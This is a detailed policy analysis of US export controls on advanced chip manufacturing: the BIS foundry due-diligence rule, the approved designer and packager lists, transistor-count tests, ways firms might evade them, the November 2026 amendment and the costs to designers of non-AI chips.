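The item about computing resources is odd, since most chip designers don't rent out computers. BIS probably carried it over from its rules for data centers.

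The committee also considers whether it needs to inspect the applicant's premises before approval. A visit could reveal that a supposed design firm has no engineers, but it would be much less useful for finding out whether a real firm intends to understate the speed of its next chip.

For the first lists, the agencies also considered whether a company had a "longstanding history" of buying advanced chips, and the volume and nature of its trade in them. BIS wrote that the committee would apply the same factors to later additions and removals. But neither factor appears in BIS's summary of the criteria in the regulation, so it is unclear how much a newcomer's short record will matter.

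BIS treats everything in an application as a continuing statement of fact, so the company must promptly report any material change, such as a new owner, even while BIS is still considering the request. The agencies can revise, suspend or revoke a listing in whole or in part, and any member of the committee can propose this. A company can ask to leave the list, but its record-keeping and reporting duties continue until BIS updates it.

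A refusal creates no new licence requirement for the company under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.16 Approved integrated circuit designers list and approved “OSAT” companies list*. The company can still obtain licences and apply again later. BIS included these assurances to avoid deterring applicants.

### Authorized designers and the foundry's reports

A designer can become authorized without any decision by BIS. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or an A:1 or A:5 country, have no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agree to give the foundry the information that the foundry must report. BIS expected this to let most designers continue without licences, because Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries account for "the vast majority" of foundries' revenues. It also reasoned that the governments of these places belong to international export-control arrangements, can control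 key items themselves, or have other incentives to see the rules followed.

BIS says in one passage that the designer must not be "located in" Macau or a D:5 country, a group that includes China, and in another that it must not be "headquartered" there. The first wording could exclude a Taiwanese company with an engineering office in Shanghai. BIS probably meant headquarters, since many eligible designers have staff in China.

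The country groups were not drawn up with chip designers in mind. Israel and Singapore both have chip-design industries, but they are in neither group, so their designers can't become authorized. Unless they are approved, these designers would need a transistor count, and according to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed that option based on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Designers headquartered in the United Arab Emirates became eligible for authorized status in July 2026 because the country joined A:5.

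Each authorized designer must go through a questionnaire, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 743*. The questions cover whether the designer is a legitimate business and whether its name matches one on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the US government's lists of restricted parties. The foundry must also screen everyone else involved in the deal. Some questions cover general warning signs, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much.

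A "yes" that the foundry can't explain counts as a red flag, and the foundry has to investigate before going ahead. The form should catch a crude front company. It would be less likely to catch a firm with real products, market prices and a name that no agency has listed, and BIS says the questions are not exhaustive.

The foundry sends the completed questionnaire to BIS with its quarterly report. The report lists the designer's name, address and contact person. For each type of chip covered, it also lists the product name, the model number if known, and the quantity sold.

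BIS was less clear about which chips foundries must report. The duty applies to foundries that make 3A090.a chips for authorized designers, and the report covers chips "specified or presumed to be specified" in 3A090.a. A chip fits neither description if its designer's datasheet has rebutted the presumption. But BIS also wrote that the datasheet counts only if the foundry complies with the reporting requirements, which would make little sense if the cleared chips never appeared in a report. A careful foundry would therefore report every advanced logic chip it ships for an authorized designer.

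The first report covered shipments from 31 January to 30 April 2025 and was due on 31 May. Later reports are also due one month after the quarter ends. BIS may therefore not learn of a chip shipped on 1 February until the end of May, when the foundry could already have shipped several months' production. The reports are more useful for spotting a pattern, such as a young company whose orders grow much faster than its visible business, than for stopping a particular shipment.

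Seven reporting deadlines had passed by December 2026. The reports are not public, so outsiders can't tell how many designers have used authorized status or whether foundries have reported on all of them. In her July 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren asked BIS for every quarterly report and questionnaire since May 2025 and the number of licence applications under the foundry rule. She doubted that BIS was still enforcing the licence requirement that gave foundries a reason to collect the information.

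When a designer moves from authorized to approved status, the foundry no longer has to report on it. BIS therefore gets less routine information about the companies it trusts most, although it reserved the power to require reporting on them if it becomes concerned.

### The deadline that moved from April to December 2026

BIS meant the easier route to authorized status to be temporary. Until 13 April 2026, a designer only had to meet the criteria and agree to reporting. After that date, it would also need to have applied for approval, and it would lose authorized status 180 days after applying, by which time the committee should have decided on the application.

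Six days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) postponed it to 31 December 2026. Morrison Foerster's overview of the November 2026 rule mentions no further extension. If BIS doesn't postpone the deadline again, designers that haven't applied will lose authorized status at the end of the year.

Under the foundry rule, a company authorized after the deadline loses that status 180 days after it submits its application. Read literally, this would penalise companies for applying early, which BIS is unlikely to have intended. A designer that applied before 4 July 2026 and is still waiting would lose its status as soon as the new terms begin, while one that applies on 31 December would keep its status until 29 June 2027.

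BIS described the arrangement differently in its April notice, writing that applications "must be received by December 31, 2026" and that applicants may be considered authorized for 180 days after that. This would solve the problem for early applicants, but it also makes 31 December look like a closing date, which would shut out a company founded in 2027. However, the notice changed only the dates in Note 1, so the note's original terms still apply and a later applicant should also get its 180 days.

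BIS appears not to have published the number of applicants. It wanted the extension partly for more time to process applications, which suggests that some companies had applied by April 2026. BIS expected 75 extra requests and forecast 20 more approvals. If all the requests were applications from designers, just over a quarter would succeed. But BIS didn't break down the 75, and some might come from packagers or concern changes to existing entries.

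The official copy of the designer list dated 17 June 2025 has the original 33 names and cites only the January 2025 rule, and BIS seems to have issued no rule since then that adds anyone. Twenty additions would expand the list by about 60 percent. As of early December 2026, BIS seems likely to bring in the stricter terms before it has publicly approved any applicant.

### Vetting companies or checking chips

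The best argument for vetting is that it doesn't depend on how chips are built. BIS has to keep raising its transistor limit as ordinary processors grow, and a new kind of arithmetic unit can make an old limit far too high. A company's ownership and compliance record remain relevant whether it designs chips at 7 nm or 1.4 nm. Vetting also works for large products that are not AI chips, for which the transistor count is useless.

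Vetting also uses the designer's knowledge of its own product, which helps only if the designer is honest. A company like Qualcomm has a strong reason to be honest, because a false datasheet for one customer's order could put its access to foundries at risk, and with it most of its revenue. A small company set up to place a single order has far less to lose.

The performance figures still come from the designer. BIS's description of the process includes no independent measurement of a chip before or after approval. Approval gives BIS some reason to believe a company's datasheets in general, but the company could change hands, or a manager could lie about one product. The duty to report material changes helps only if the company is honest enough to comply.

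A company's record is also hard to judge. BIS put TSMC on the packager list about three months after TechInsights reported finding a TSMC die in a Huawei processor. BIS also listed GlobalFoundries, which it had fined $500,000 in November 2024 for shipping wafers without a licence to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Neither case shows that the company would lie about a transistor count. GlobalFoundries had reported its own violations, and TSMC seems to have been deceived by its customer. The agencies evidently judged overall reliability, but they published no reasons that a rejected applicant could compare with its own case.

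The objection that the list favours incumbents is partly right. BIS picked the first 33 designers itself, while their competitors have to apply, wait and satisfy a committee whose agencies must all agree. Established companies can also more easily show a long record of compliance. *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on China, describes the rule as creating an "allied whitelist". That term fits authorized status, which is open to designers across allied countries, better than it fits the approved list, which is almost four-fifths American.

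Until now, authorized status has protected most of the excluded companies from serious harm. A start-up in Germany or Taiwan could file some paperwork and rebut the presumption on the same kind of evidence as Nvidia. The new terms will be harder on start-ups because a new design commonly takes more than a year to reach production. A company that applies when it starts designing will have used up its 180 days before it has anything to ship. If it waits until the first wafers are nearly ready, it will be covered for those, but a slow decision could leave it without status during its first large production run. BIS doesn't say in its explanation of the rule whether a second application would start another 180 days.

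BIS estimated that the extra paperwork would take 385 hours for the 20 additional approved designers, or about 19 hours each. A start-up could manage that even if the true figure is several times higher. An open-ended wait for approval is a larger risk, because investors and customers may hesitate to commit to a chip that the foundry might not be allowed to deliver.

The delays also weaken security. Until the deadline, a designer in an eligible country can clear a chip of any size without any US official having reviewed the company. BIS extended that arrangement by more than eight months so that legitimate designers wouldn't lose their status while they waited. A faster committee would have helped them without letting unreviewed companies vouch for their own chips. BIS could also buy a few finished products each year and compare them with their datasheets, starting with those from designers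 it has never vetted.

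## How the tests can be evaded and how the November 2026 rule responded

A company that wants AI chips it can't legally buy might try to get past the foundry by ordering dies that look harmless individually, hiding its owners, or relying on a trusted company to give false figures. In the 2025 foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported "persistent efforts" to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and the Sophgo affair is a detailed public example of dies that ended up with someone other than the customer. But there seems to be no public case of a false transistor count, or of an approved or authorized designer misstating a chip's performance, only arguments that these could happen. Such cases would also be hard for outsiders to spot, since both ways of clearing a chip date from January 2025 and the foundries' reports to BIS aren't public.

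### Chips that stay under the limit

A designer who orders small dies and has them joined later gains little under the 2025 foundry rule, because BIS counts the transistors in the finished package and trusts only some packagers to report that count. Huawei's processors with two TSMC dies show that joining dies works, but the published accounts don't establish that anyone sized those dies to avoid Red Flag 19.

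An approved packager makes its attestation before the package exists, and the customer may change its plans or may have lied about them. Suppose a packager receives 10,000 dies for a single-die product, and the customer then asks for 4,000 of them back unpackaged. The packager can't simply hand them over, because the presumption also applies to its own shipments and its attestation was about a different product. This safeguard depends on honest staff and good records. BIS doesn't require a routine report comparing the dies a packager received with those it packaged or scrapped, though such a report would probably take little work to produce.

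The count also covers only the transistors within a single package. Two packages with 22 billion transistors each will pass, even if the buyer mounts them on one circuit board. BIS had good reason to limit the count this way, since foundries and packagers often don't know which board a chip will go on. The slower links between packages would deter only some buyers.

The simplest way to evade the transistor count is to design an AI chip that fits under the limit, which is possible because BIS published it. Alibaba's and Groq's chips would have fit. The packager's attestation would be true, and the foundry might never learn how fast the chip was. Better counting wouldn't catch such chips, so BIS also has to ask who the customer is.

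### Hidden Chinese ownership

Neither a Chinese designer nor its foreign subsidiary can become approved or authorized, so both have a reason to hide where they come from. BIS relies mainly on foundries to catch those that do.

The questionnaire that foundries complete for authorized designers asks about every company in the designer's corporate hierarchy, including subsidiaries and the ultimate beneficial owner. Several questions look for signs that the business isn't what it claims to be:

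- It has no website, or its web server or phone number is in a different place from its address.
- Public corporate records contradict its description of itself, for example by showing only a few employees at a supposedly large company.
- It is ordering more chips than a company of its size would need.
- Payments come from companies in third countries that have no other part in the deal.

A patient organiser could prepare for most of these questions by giving the company a working website, a plausible number of staff and a local bank account.

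The form's ownership question can also miss some Chinese owners. It covers companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Read literally, it excludes an investor in Shanghai who personally owns the whole designer, because an individual has no headquarters. A Chinese fund that holds 40 percent of the shares, alongside several founders, might not count as a parent either. A careful foundry would ask about both, though this goes beyond the form's wording.

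Foundries had to complete the questionnaire only for authorized designers. A designer that relied on a transistor count didn't need any such status, so the foundry didn't have to complete one or list the customer in its quarterly report. The foundry still had to check the Entity List and heed ordinary red flags. But if a new company in Singapore ordered small 7 nm chips from TSMC and had them packaged by an approved company, BIS might never have heard of the new company.

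Sophgo allegedly concealed the customer behind its order, but it was openly a Chinese company, so it isn't a good example of hidden nationality. As evidence of hidden ownership, BIS cited only its general observations and open-source reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and other means.

### False figures from a trusted company

A false datasheet would help an evader more than a false transistor count, because a designer's datasheet can clear a chip of any size. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the rule as BIS's attempt to gain direct visibility, but foundries still rely on what approved and authorized designers tell them.

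BIS can compare an approved designer's datasheet with the company's application. On the application form, the company must list the advanced logic chips it expects to make, a requirement that BIS's summary of the process omits. The company must also give the chips' intended uses, export classifications and performance figures, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. If it described a slow networking chip in its application and later ordered a much larger die, BIS would have grounds to ask questions.

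The first 33 approved designers never had to fill in this form, and authorized designers haven't had to so far. The foundries' quarterly reports on authorized designers don't give a chip's TPP or performance density either. To check a designer's figures, BIS would have to ask for the datasheet and then find a way to test the chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was stricter about finished chips in January 2026, when it made independent testing in the United States a condition of some exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. BIS therefore doesn't rely on Nvidia's own account of how those chips perform, whereas a foundry can accept the statements of an authorized start-up that no US official has reviewed.

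The difference is partly practical, because nobody can run a finished-product test on a bare wafer. But designers normally receive a small batch of samples before they order large quantities. BIS could let the foundry ship the samples based on the datasheet and require a test before volume production. This would catch crude lies more reliably than subtle ones, because a dishonest designer could still slow the chip down during the test.

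The foundry or packager supplies the transistor count, so a false count would have to come from one of them. The customer can distort it only indirectly, by misdescribing what will go into the package. Foundries and packagers also have much more to lose than a shell company. TSMC faces a possible penalty of $1 billion or more over dies it apparently didn't know were going to Huawei, and a company that knowingly gave a false count could expect less leniency.

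Investigators would also find it easier to check a count afterwards. The package described earlier has two 5 nm dies of 160 square millimetres each, which the quick method puts at 44.8 billion transistors. Anyone who opened it could measure 320 square millimetres of 5 nm silicon. To report fewer than 30 billion, a packager would have to assume a density below 94 million per square millimetre, which is about right for 7 nm but far too low for 5 nm. It could instead claim that the foundry had counted from the layout, but that count would have to be a third below the quick estimate. For Xiaomi's phone processor, the layout count and the quick estimate differ by between 13 and 21 percent.

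A small lie about the transistor count is safer for a packager than a large one. If it reported 29 billion transistors when the package had 31 billion, it could blame the difference on uncertainty about density or dummy transistors. But the customer would gain little, because a package with 31 billion transistors isn't much more powerful than one with 29 billion.

### Chips that never face the tests

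The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers, so it can't stop someone from smuggling finished chips. For example, a foundry can correctly identify an H100 as an AI chip from an approved designer, with an accurate transistor count and datasheet, and a buyer could still divert it to China later.

Governments have struggled to keep track of such buyers. The spring 2026 dispute over Chinese AI companies in countries such as Malaysia, which Quartz (2026) also covered, was about finished chips of this kind. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the Malaysian government was still seeking buyers' names in December, presumably because it can't identify all of them from its own records.

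Chinese companies can also rent computing power without owning any chips. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center outside China could therefore buy AI chips legally and rent them to a Chinese AI developer.

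The November 2026 rule restricts these arrangements by requiring an exporter to get a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centers run as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by spreading the work over several buildings. The control doesn't cover smaller rentals, and BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

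The tests also do little to restrict chips that Chinese foundries make for Chinese designers. A Chinese foundry that makes processors for Huawei has no reason to ask BIS for a licence or look for an approved packager, even if US rules apply to its chips.

BIS tries to limit these foundries by restricting their equipment. The January 2025 rule that created the presumption also extended some of BIS's controls on foreign-made chipmaking tools to every plant that makes advanced-node chips in Macau or a D:5 country, including plants that aren't on the Entity List. The more AI chips Chinese foundries can make despite these controls, the less Chinese designers need to deceive TSMC, and the less the presumption can achieve.

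### What the November 2026 rule changed

In its summary of the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had reduced the "number of pathways" for designers in places where advanced AI chips need a licence.

According to 이 in the Electronic Times, designers in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country can no longer use either transistor count, whether it comes from the foundry or from an approved packager. The same applies to designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, and to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. All of these designers now need approved or authorized status to rebut the presumption.

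This usually means approved status, because authorized designers must be headquartered in Taiwan or an A:1 or A:5 country. The table below assumes that the designer and its ultimate parent are based in the same place.

| Where the designer is based | Transistor counts | Authorized status | Approved status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macau or a D:5 country, such as China | Closed | Not available | Not available |
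| A D:1 or D:4 country outside D:5 | Closed | Not available | Can apply |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Closed | Not available | Can apply |
| Taiwan or an A:1 or A:5 country | Open | Available, but from 2027 only with an application | Can apply |
| A country in none of these groups, such as the Philippines | Open | Not available | Can apply |

The scope is harder to determine for companies that operate in several countries. BIS's summary describes the affected designers as "located in" the listed places but justifies the rule by referring to companies "headquartered" there. The summary says clearly that a parent company in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country matters, but is less clear about a parent in one of the five added countries. A foundry whose German customer has a Singaporean parent would need to check the wording of the amended Note 1 rather than rely on a summary.

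Israel is another difficult case. It belongs to D:4, so by 이's description its designers would lose both counts. But when BIS introduced its licence requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries in October 2023, it left out those also in A:5 or in A:6, another group of partner countries that includes Israel. If BIS kept that exclusion when it restored the requirement, Israel isn't among the destinations that "face a license requirement", and its designers may still be able to use the counts.

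BIS's summary applies the exemption for US-headquartered companies to the new licence requirement for the five countries, but not explicitly to the presumption. A US start-up's design subsidiary in Singapore might therefore be unable to use either transistor count. The foundry would then have to treat the subsidiary's chip as a 3A090.a chip, but could still ship it to the subsidiary without a licence if it reported the shipment.

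BIS said it amended the rule to give the US government "critical oversight" of companies headquartered in certain countries that seek to use advanced chipmaking in third countries. Under the old rules, a foundry could clear such a company's chip with a transistor count and never tell BIS about the company. Now the company must apply for approval, or someone must apply for a licence whenever a shipment needs one, and US officials will see the application either way.

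이 describes a more specific aim. Chinese investors could set up disguised companies in Southeast Asia, design AI chips with transistor counts below the limit, and have foundries in South Korea or Taiwan make them. This is plausible, and the published tests didn't rule it out, but BIS's summary doesn't mention anyone doing it.

The presumption was a small part of the rule. The press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), discusses rented computing and doesn't mention foundries. It also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so companies can still ask about the unclear cases.

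After the amendment, the transistor count matters in few cases. Now that the worldwide licence requirement is gone, a foundry can usually ship a 3A090.a chip to a designer in the Philippines without a licence, so it doesn't need to rebut the presumption. It does need a licence to ship such a chip to a designer in Singapore, but that designer can't use the count. The count still helps when a designer based elsewhere wants its chips sent through a country on the list. For example, if the Philippine designer used an approved packager with a plant in Malaysia, the packager's count could allow the foundry to ship the wafers there without a licence.

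### What the change concedes about the count

BIS rejects transistor counts for some designers' chips because of where the designer is based, even though an approved packager can count the transistors in a Singaporean designer's chip as accurately as those in a German designer's. BIS has in effect conceded that a low count isn't enough to show that a chip is harmless when the customer might be hiding something.

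BIS could still be right that designs under the limit are very unlikely to be advanced AI chips, but the risk may be higher for orders from some places than from others. As an invented example, suppose that one in 10,000 such designs from low-risk countries is a disguised AI chip, and one in 100 from high-risk countries. If foundries cleared 500 designs from each group, they would expect to miss about five disguised AI chips from the high-risk countries and almost certainly none from the others. BIS could therefore reasonably accept a transistor count from one designer and reject the same transistor count from another.

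BIS may also have changed what it is trying to control. The presumption began as a way to find AI chips that customers had misdescribed. "Critical oversight" of companies that want access to advanced foundries is a broader aim, and it would justify reviewing a designer even if everyone agreed that its chip was for a phone. BIS hasn't said it has adopted this aim, but the amendment makes more sense as a way to learn who is using the foundries than as a better way to identify AI chips.

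One clear advantage of testing location is that the foundry doesn't have to investigate ownership. It is badly placed to discover that a company in Kuala Lumpur secretly belongs to a Chinese group. Under the amended presumption, it can refuse the transistor count because of the address alone and leave the question of ownership to US agencies with access to intelligence.

But a company can change its address far more easily than it can design a chip, since registering in another country may take only weeks. An evader could also choose a country with easier rules. For example, a front company with headquarters in the United Arab Emirates and a concealed Chinese parent could now seek authorized status. Until the end of December, it could then use its own datasheet to clear a chip of any size, while an honest designer in Singapore couldn't use a transistor count to clear even a tiny controller.

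Once the Bureau of Industry and Security's stricter terms begin in 2027, the front company would have to describe its ownership and planned chips to US officials. But it could keep vouching for its own chips for up to 180 days while the officials considered its application.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the new licence requirement after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS could use this power to add countries as front companies move to them. If it also stopped designers in each added country from relying on the transistor counts, as it did for the first five, legitimate designers there without approved status could no longer use the counts either.

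## What the rule costs customers who do not make AI chips

Few of the designers who lost the option of using transistor counts to clear their chips in November 2026 are likely to make AI chips. The rule presumes that chips made at 16/14 nm or smaller are AI chips, but foundries now use those processes for many ordinary products. The cost of clearing such a chip depends mostly on its size, where the designer is headquartered and which company packages it.

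### Phone, car, network and mining chips

Chips at 7 nm or below brought in 74 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2024, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts 14/16nm Chip Shipments to Chinese IC Firms* (2025). The presumption covers all of those chips and the 16 nm generation. Nvidia and other AI customers account for much of the revenue, but by TSMC's breakdown, phones made up about 35 percent of its total revenue that quarter and cars about 4 percent. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC bans more chip sales to China* reports that US and European car companies are among the customers for 16 nm chips.

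Most of these products have few enough transistors to pass the count. Wi-Fi controllers and bitcoin-mining chips have far fewer than 30 billion, and Xiaomi's phone processor is also well below that number. Their designers still have to find an eligible company to do the counting. Large switches and server processors have too many transistors to pass, although they are poor at AI work. Driver-assistance processors may pass or fail. Tesla's has 6 billion transistors, while the Chinese carmaker Nio says its 5 nm NX9031 has more than 50 billion.

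Approved and authorized designers can send a datasheet instead of going through the transistor count. In early 2025, the burden therefore fell mainly on designers who could not get either status, and Chinese companies were probably the largest group of these.

### TSMC's notices to Chinese designers

Foundries had to comply with the 2025 foundry rule from 31 January 2025, during the Lunar New Year holiday. About a week later, the trade press reported that TSMC had told many Chinese designers it would hold back chips at 16/14 nm and below unless an approved packager handled them. *TSMC tightens restrictions on Chinese IC firms* (Wang) adds that TSMC wanted a copy of the packager's certification before shipping. *Chinese IC firms may shift 14nm orders to SMIC* (DIGITIMES) reports that TSMC had already suspended some shipments because the paperwork was missing.

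According to TechNode's *New US sanctions halt TSMC shipments* (2025), these designers could instead apply to the US Commerce Department. The rule also allowed TSMC to package the chips itself and attest to their transistor count. The reports don't mention this option, perhaps because TSMC's own packaging lines mostly serve large customers with expensive chips.

The articles about these notices draw on fewer independent sources than their number suggests. TrendForce, TechNode and Wang all rely on the Chinese trade outlet ijiwei, although ijiwei said it had confirmed the change with several designers. Tom's Hardware cites Taiwan's *United Daily News*. The notices were probably real, but none of these sources reports how many companies, wafers or dollars were involved, and nobody seems to have measured the cost.

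Ijiwei's sources said that companies without an approved packager faced severe delays. For certain sensitive orders, some designers had to let outside firms handle tape-out (the final transfer of the layout to the foundry), production, packaging and testing, and could not intervene. This would be a considerable loss of control, because a design company normally chooses its packager and writes the test program itself.

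Changing packagers is slow even when the new one has spare capacity. Engineers may have to redesign the base that carries the die, set up the tests again and check the first samples. Car chips take longer because the car industry's usual standard, AEC-Q100, calls for new reliability tests when assembly moves to another plant. One common test keeps packaged chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

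Tom's Hardware reports that the restrictions forced many Chinese companies to move their packaging to approved firms. BIS approved no Chinese packagers, so those packagers presumably lost work, but the reports give no amounts. DIGITIMES suggested that designers might move 14 nm orders from TSMC to SMIC, China's largest foundry. This prediction is more plausible for new designs than for chips already in production, because switching foundries requires redoing much of a chip's layout. If designers did switch, BIS would know less about those chips than when TSMC made them.

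TrendForce's *US Export Control Updates Announced on January 16th* (2025) predicted that the rule could affect TSMC's revenue by 1 to 3 percent, or roughly $0.9 billion to $2.7 billion a year based on its 2024 revenue of about $90 billion. TSMC's revenue grew by about a third in 2025, mostly because of demand for AI chips, and the totals can't show whether the prediction was right. TSMC's 2024 annual report includes a general risk warning that export controls could raise its manufacturing costs and hurt its customers' sales.

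### BIS's estimate of the burden

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the 2025 foundry rule to produce 375 more licence applications a year, each taking 29.4 minutes, or about 184 hours in all. It also expected 1,704 further submissions, to BIS or between companies, taking 385 hours. The total is about 14 weeks of work for one full-time employee, spread over the whole industry.

The second estimate works out at under 14 minutes per submission. That seems optimistic if the submissions include the long questionnaire on authorized designers.

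The larger problem is that BIS estimated only the time companies spend on paperwork. An application that takes half an hour to submit can hold up a shipment for months, since US rules give the agencies up to 90 days to decide it or refer it to the President, and some waiting time doesn't count towards the limit. Suppose a designer has $20 million worth of wafers waiting for 90 days and pays 8 percent annual interest. The delay costs almost $400,000 in interest, plus any penalty for missing a phone launch. BIS's figures also leave out the cost of changing packager and the orders a designer loses if its customers stop waiting.

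BIS made no separate estimate for small businesses. US law generally requires one when an agency must propose a rule for public comment before issuing it, but export-control rules are exempt from that step. BIS took comments after the rule was in force.

Most foundry business could probably continue without a licence under the rule, because most of the revenue comes from places whose designers can become authorized. Tom's Hardware puts China's share of TSMC's revenue at around 8 percent in 2023, and the other excluded countries are much smaller customers.

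BIS concluded from the revenue figure that most designers could proceed, but that doesn't follow. TSMC had 522 customers in 2024, and the largest two accounted for about a third of its revenue. Dozens of small designers could lose access to advanced nodes with little effect on a foundry's sales. The revenue figure is good evidence that the rule would not badly damage TSMC, but little evidence of how it would affect a small designer, such as a start-up in Singapore.

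### The Semiconductor Industry Association's requests

The Semiconductor Industry Association sent BIS seven requests about the foundry rule in March 2025. Three of them, discussed earlier, would exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, end attestations for wafers going to an approved packager, and exclude dummy transistors from the count. The exemption would help the most customers because it would free most Wi-Fi, mining and car chips from the presumption, but it would also free small, efficient AI accelerators.

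The association also asked BIS to exempt multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. Each customer usually gets a few hundred dies per design. Under the rule, a small designer without approved or authorized status has to find an approved packager even for this first batch, and a large packager may have little interest in an order that small.

BIS could instead accept the foundry's own attestation that a prototype has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The association suggested that, if BIS wanted a cap, it could waive the approved-packager requirement for up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer on each shared production run.

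The 600-die cap looks fairly safe. Even if every die matched the 210-square-millimetre version of the H100 described earlier, the combined TPP of 600 dies would equal that of about 155 H100s. The 10-wafer cap is much looser, because ten wafers could hold about 2,900 dies of that size, although a customer on a shared wafer gets only part of the space. Neither cap limits how many runs a customer can join in a year. With an annual limit, this request would carry little risk and would help small designers more than any of the other six.

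Another request concerned test chips that a foundry makes to check its own processes. The foundry may send them to an approved packager, which returns them, and nobody else uses them. BIS could exempt these chips with almost no loss of security, provided the packager does return them.

The association's request on subsidiaries is harder to accept. It wanted every subsidiary of an approved packager to count as approved, and argued that foreign competitors would otherwise take business from US-owned plants abroad. Some of those plants are in China, and their staff could face the same pressure to give false information that led BIS to keep Chinese companies off the lists. The association's fallback proposal is better. The approved parent company would make the attestation for a plant in a D:5 country, and so put its own status at risk.

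The association's last request would tighten the rule by limiting who can apply for the packager list to companies that design or package chips. BIS also lets companies that only test chips apply, but the association pointed out that only the company that packages a chip can confirm its transistor count.

In its seven requests, the association did not ask BIS to approve designers faster, which is probably what start-ups need most. The association represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, including companies that were already on the designer list. It complained more broadly that export controls were pushing foreign customers towards non-US suppliers, but it gave no estimate of what the foundry rule had cost. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule doesn't mention any of the requests.

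### A phone-chip designer in China and a small designer in Singapore

The table covers two companies that each design a 7 nm chip with 10 billion transistors. Neither has approved status, and the Singaporean company has no Chinese parent.

| Period | Designer in China | Designer in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Before 31 January 2025 | The foundry could ship if it saw no red flag | The same |
| 31 January to mid-May 2025 | The foundry needed a transistor count or a licence | The same |
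| Mid-May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | The same as before | Unclear whether the foundry needed a licence if it had no count |
| Since 19 November 2026 | The foundry needs a licence | The designer needs approved status, or the foundry needs a licence to ship to Singapore |

The first change was expensive for the Chinese designer, but it could keep ordering from TSMC by moving its packaging to an approved company. The November 2026 rule ended that option, whichever packager the designer uses.

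The company also had less time to prepare. BIS gave 15 days' notice in January 2025, but in November 2026 it made the text public only three days before the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster mentions a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way. The grace period doesn't appear to help with wafers still in production, and an advanced chip can spend several months in the foundry.

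The foundry can apply for a licence, but the outcome is hard to predict. The conditions for case-by-case review of exports to China suit finished data-center chips such as Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the new rule doesn't explain how it would treat a phone processor that is only presumed to be an AI chip.

A Chinese phone maker can still buy processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek, which are approved designers. Chinese consumers may notice little difference, but companies that invested in their own chips could lose a great deal. Xiaomi said in May 2025 that it had spent 13.5 billion yuan (about $1.9 billion) on its phone-chip programme. A carmaker has fewer options, because it designs a car's electronics and software around a particular processor and can't quickly replace it.

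Morales's article on the new rule reports that TSMC has paused shipments to Chinese designers. This is the most direct sign so far that the rule affects customers who do not make AI chips, but the pause could end when licences arrive. It is too early to say how many orders these customers will lose.

The Singaporean designer has more options. It can apply for approved status, though BIS appears to have added no designers since January 2025. It can also keep its chips out of Singapore. If TSMC sends the wafers to a packager in Taiwan and the packager ships the finished chips to a customer in Germany, neither company would normally need a licence, even though the presumption still applies. But the designer's engineers in Singapore need samples to test, and a designer that uses a packager in Malaysia might have to move that work elsewhere.

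The rule could affect competition in Bitcoin mining. Bitdeer, a mining company based in Singapore, designs its own chips and has TSMC make them. Its American rival Block has been on the list of approved designers from the start. Both design chips that are useless for AI, but Block can clear its chips with a datasheet, while Bitdeer would need approval first.

The change also came as designers in the region were seeking more advanced work. Tan (2026), in *Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus*, reported in October that Malaysian companies and Singapore's Quest Global had become partners in Rapidus's 2 nm process. Every logic chip made with that process falls under the presumption. The 2025 rule doesn't define "designer", so if a Malaysian firm does design work for a Japanese client, it isn't obvious which of them is the designer. The answer could determine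 whether Rapidus may use a transistor count.

Governments and businesses in Singapore and Malaysia have asked for easier access or clearer instructions. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that Singapore is studying the new rule, and *Clearer US chip rules sought* (The Star, 2026) reports a call for more guidance for Malaysian companies. Both articles are about licences for AI chips, so they are weak evidence of how the change to the presumption has affected local designers.

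### Korean foundries and packagers

Six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. In early 2025 their approval was a selling point, because Chinese designers needed an approved packager to keep receiving chips from TSMC. It isn't clear from the reports whether any of that work went to South Korea. The November 2026 rule removed that selling point with designers in China and the five added countries.

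이 reported two days before the rule took effect that the Korean industry feared harm to Samsung's foundry business and to the packagers. The six companies are unlikely to be equally exposed. Doosan Tesna mainly tests chips, while LB Semicon and Steco do much of their work on display drivers. Foundries make most display drivers at older nodes that the presumption doesn't cover. Samsung probably has the most to lose, because it could previously make a small designer's chip, package it and attest to its transistor count without involving another company.

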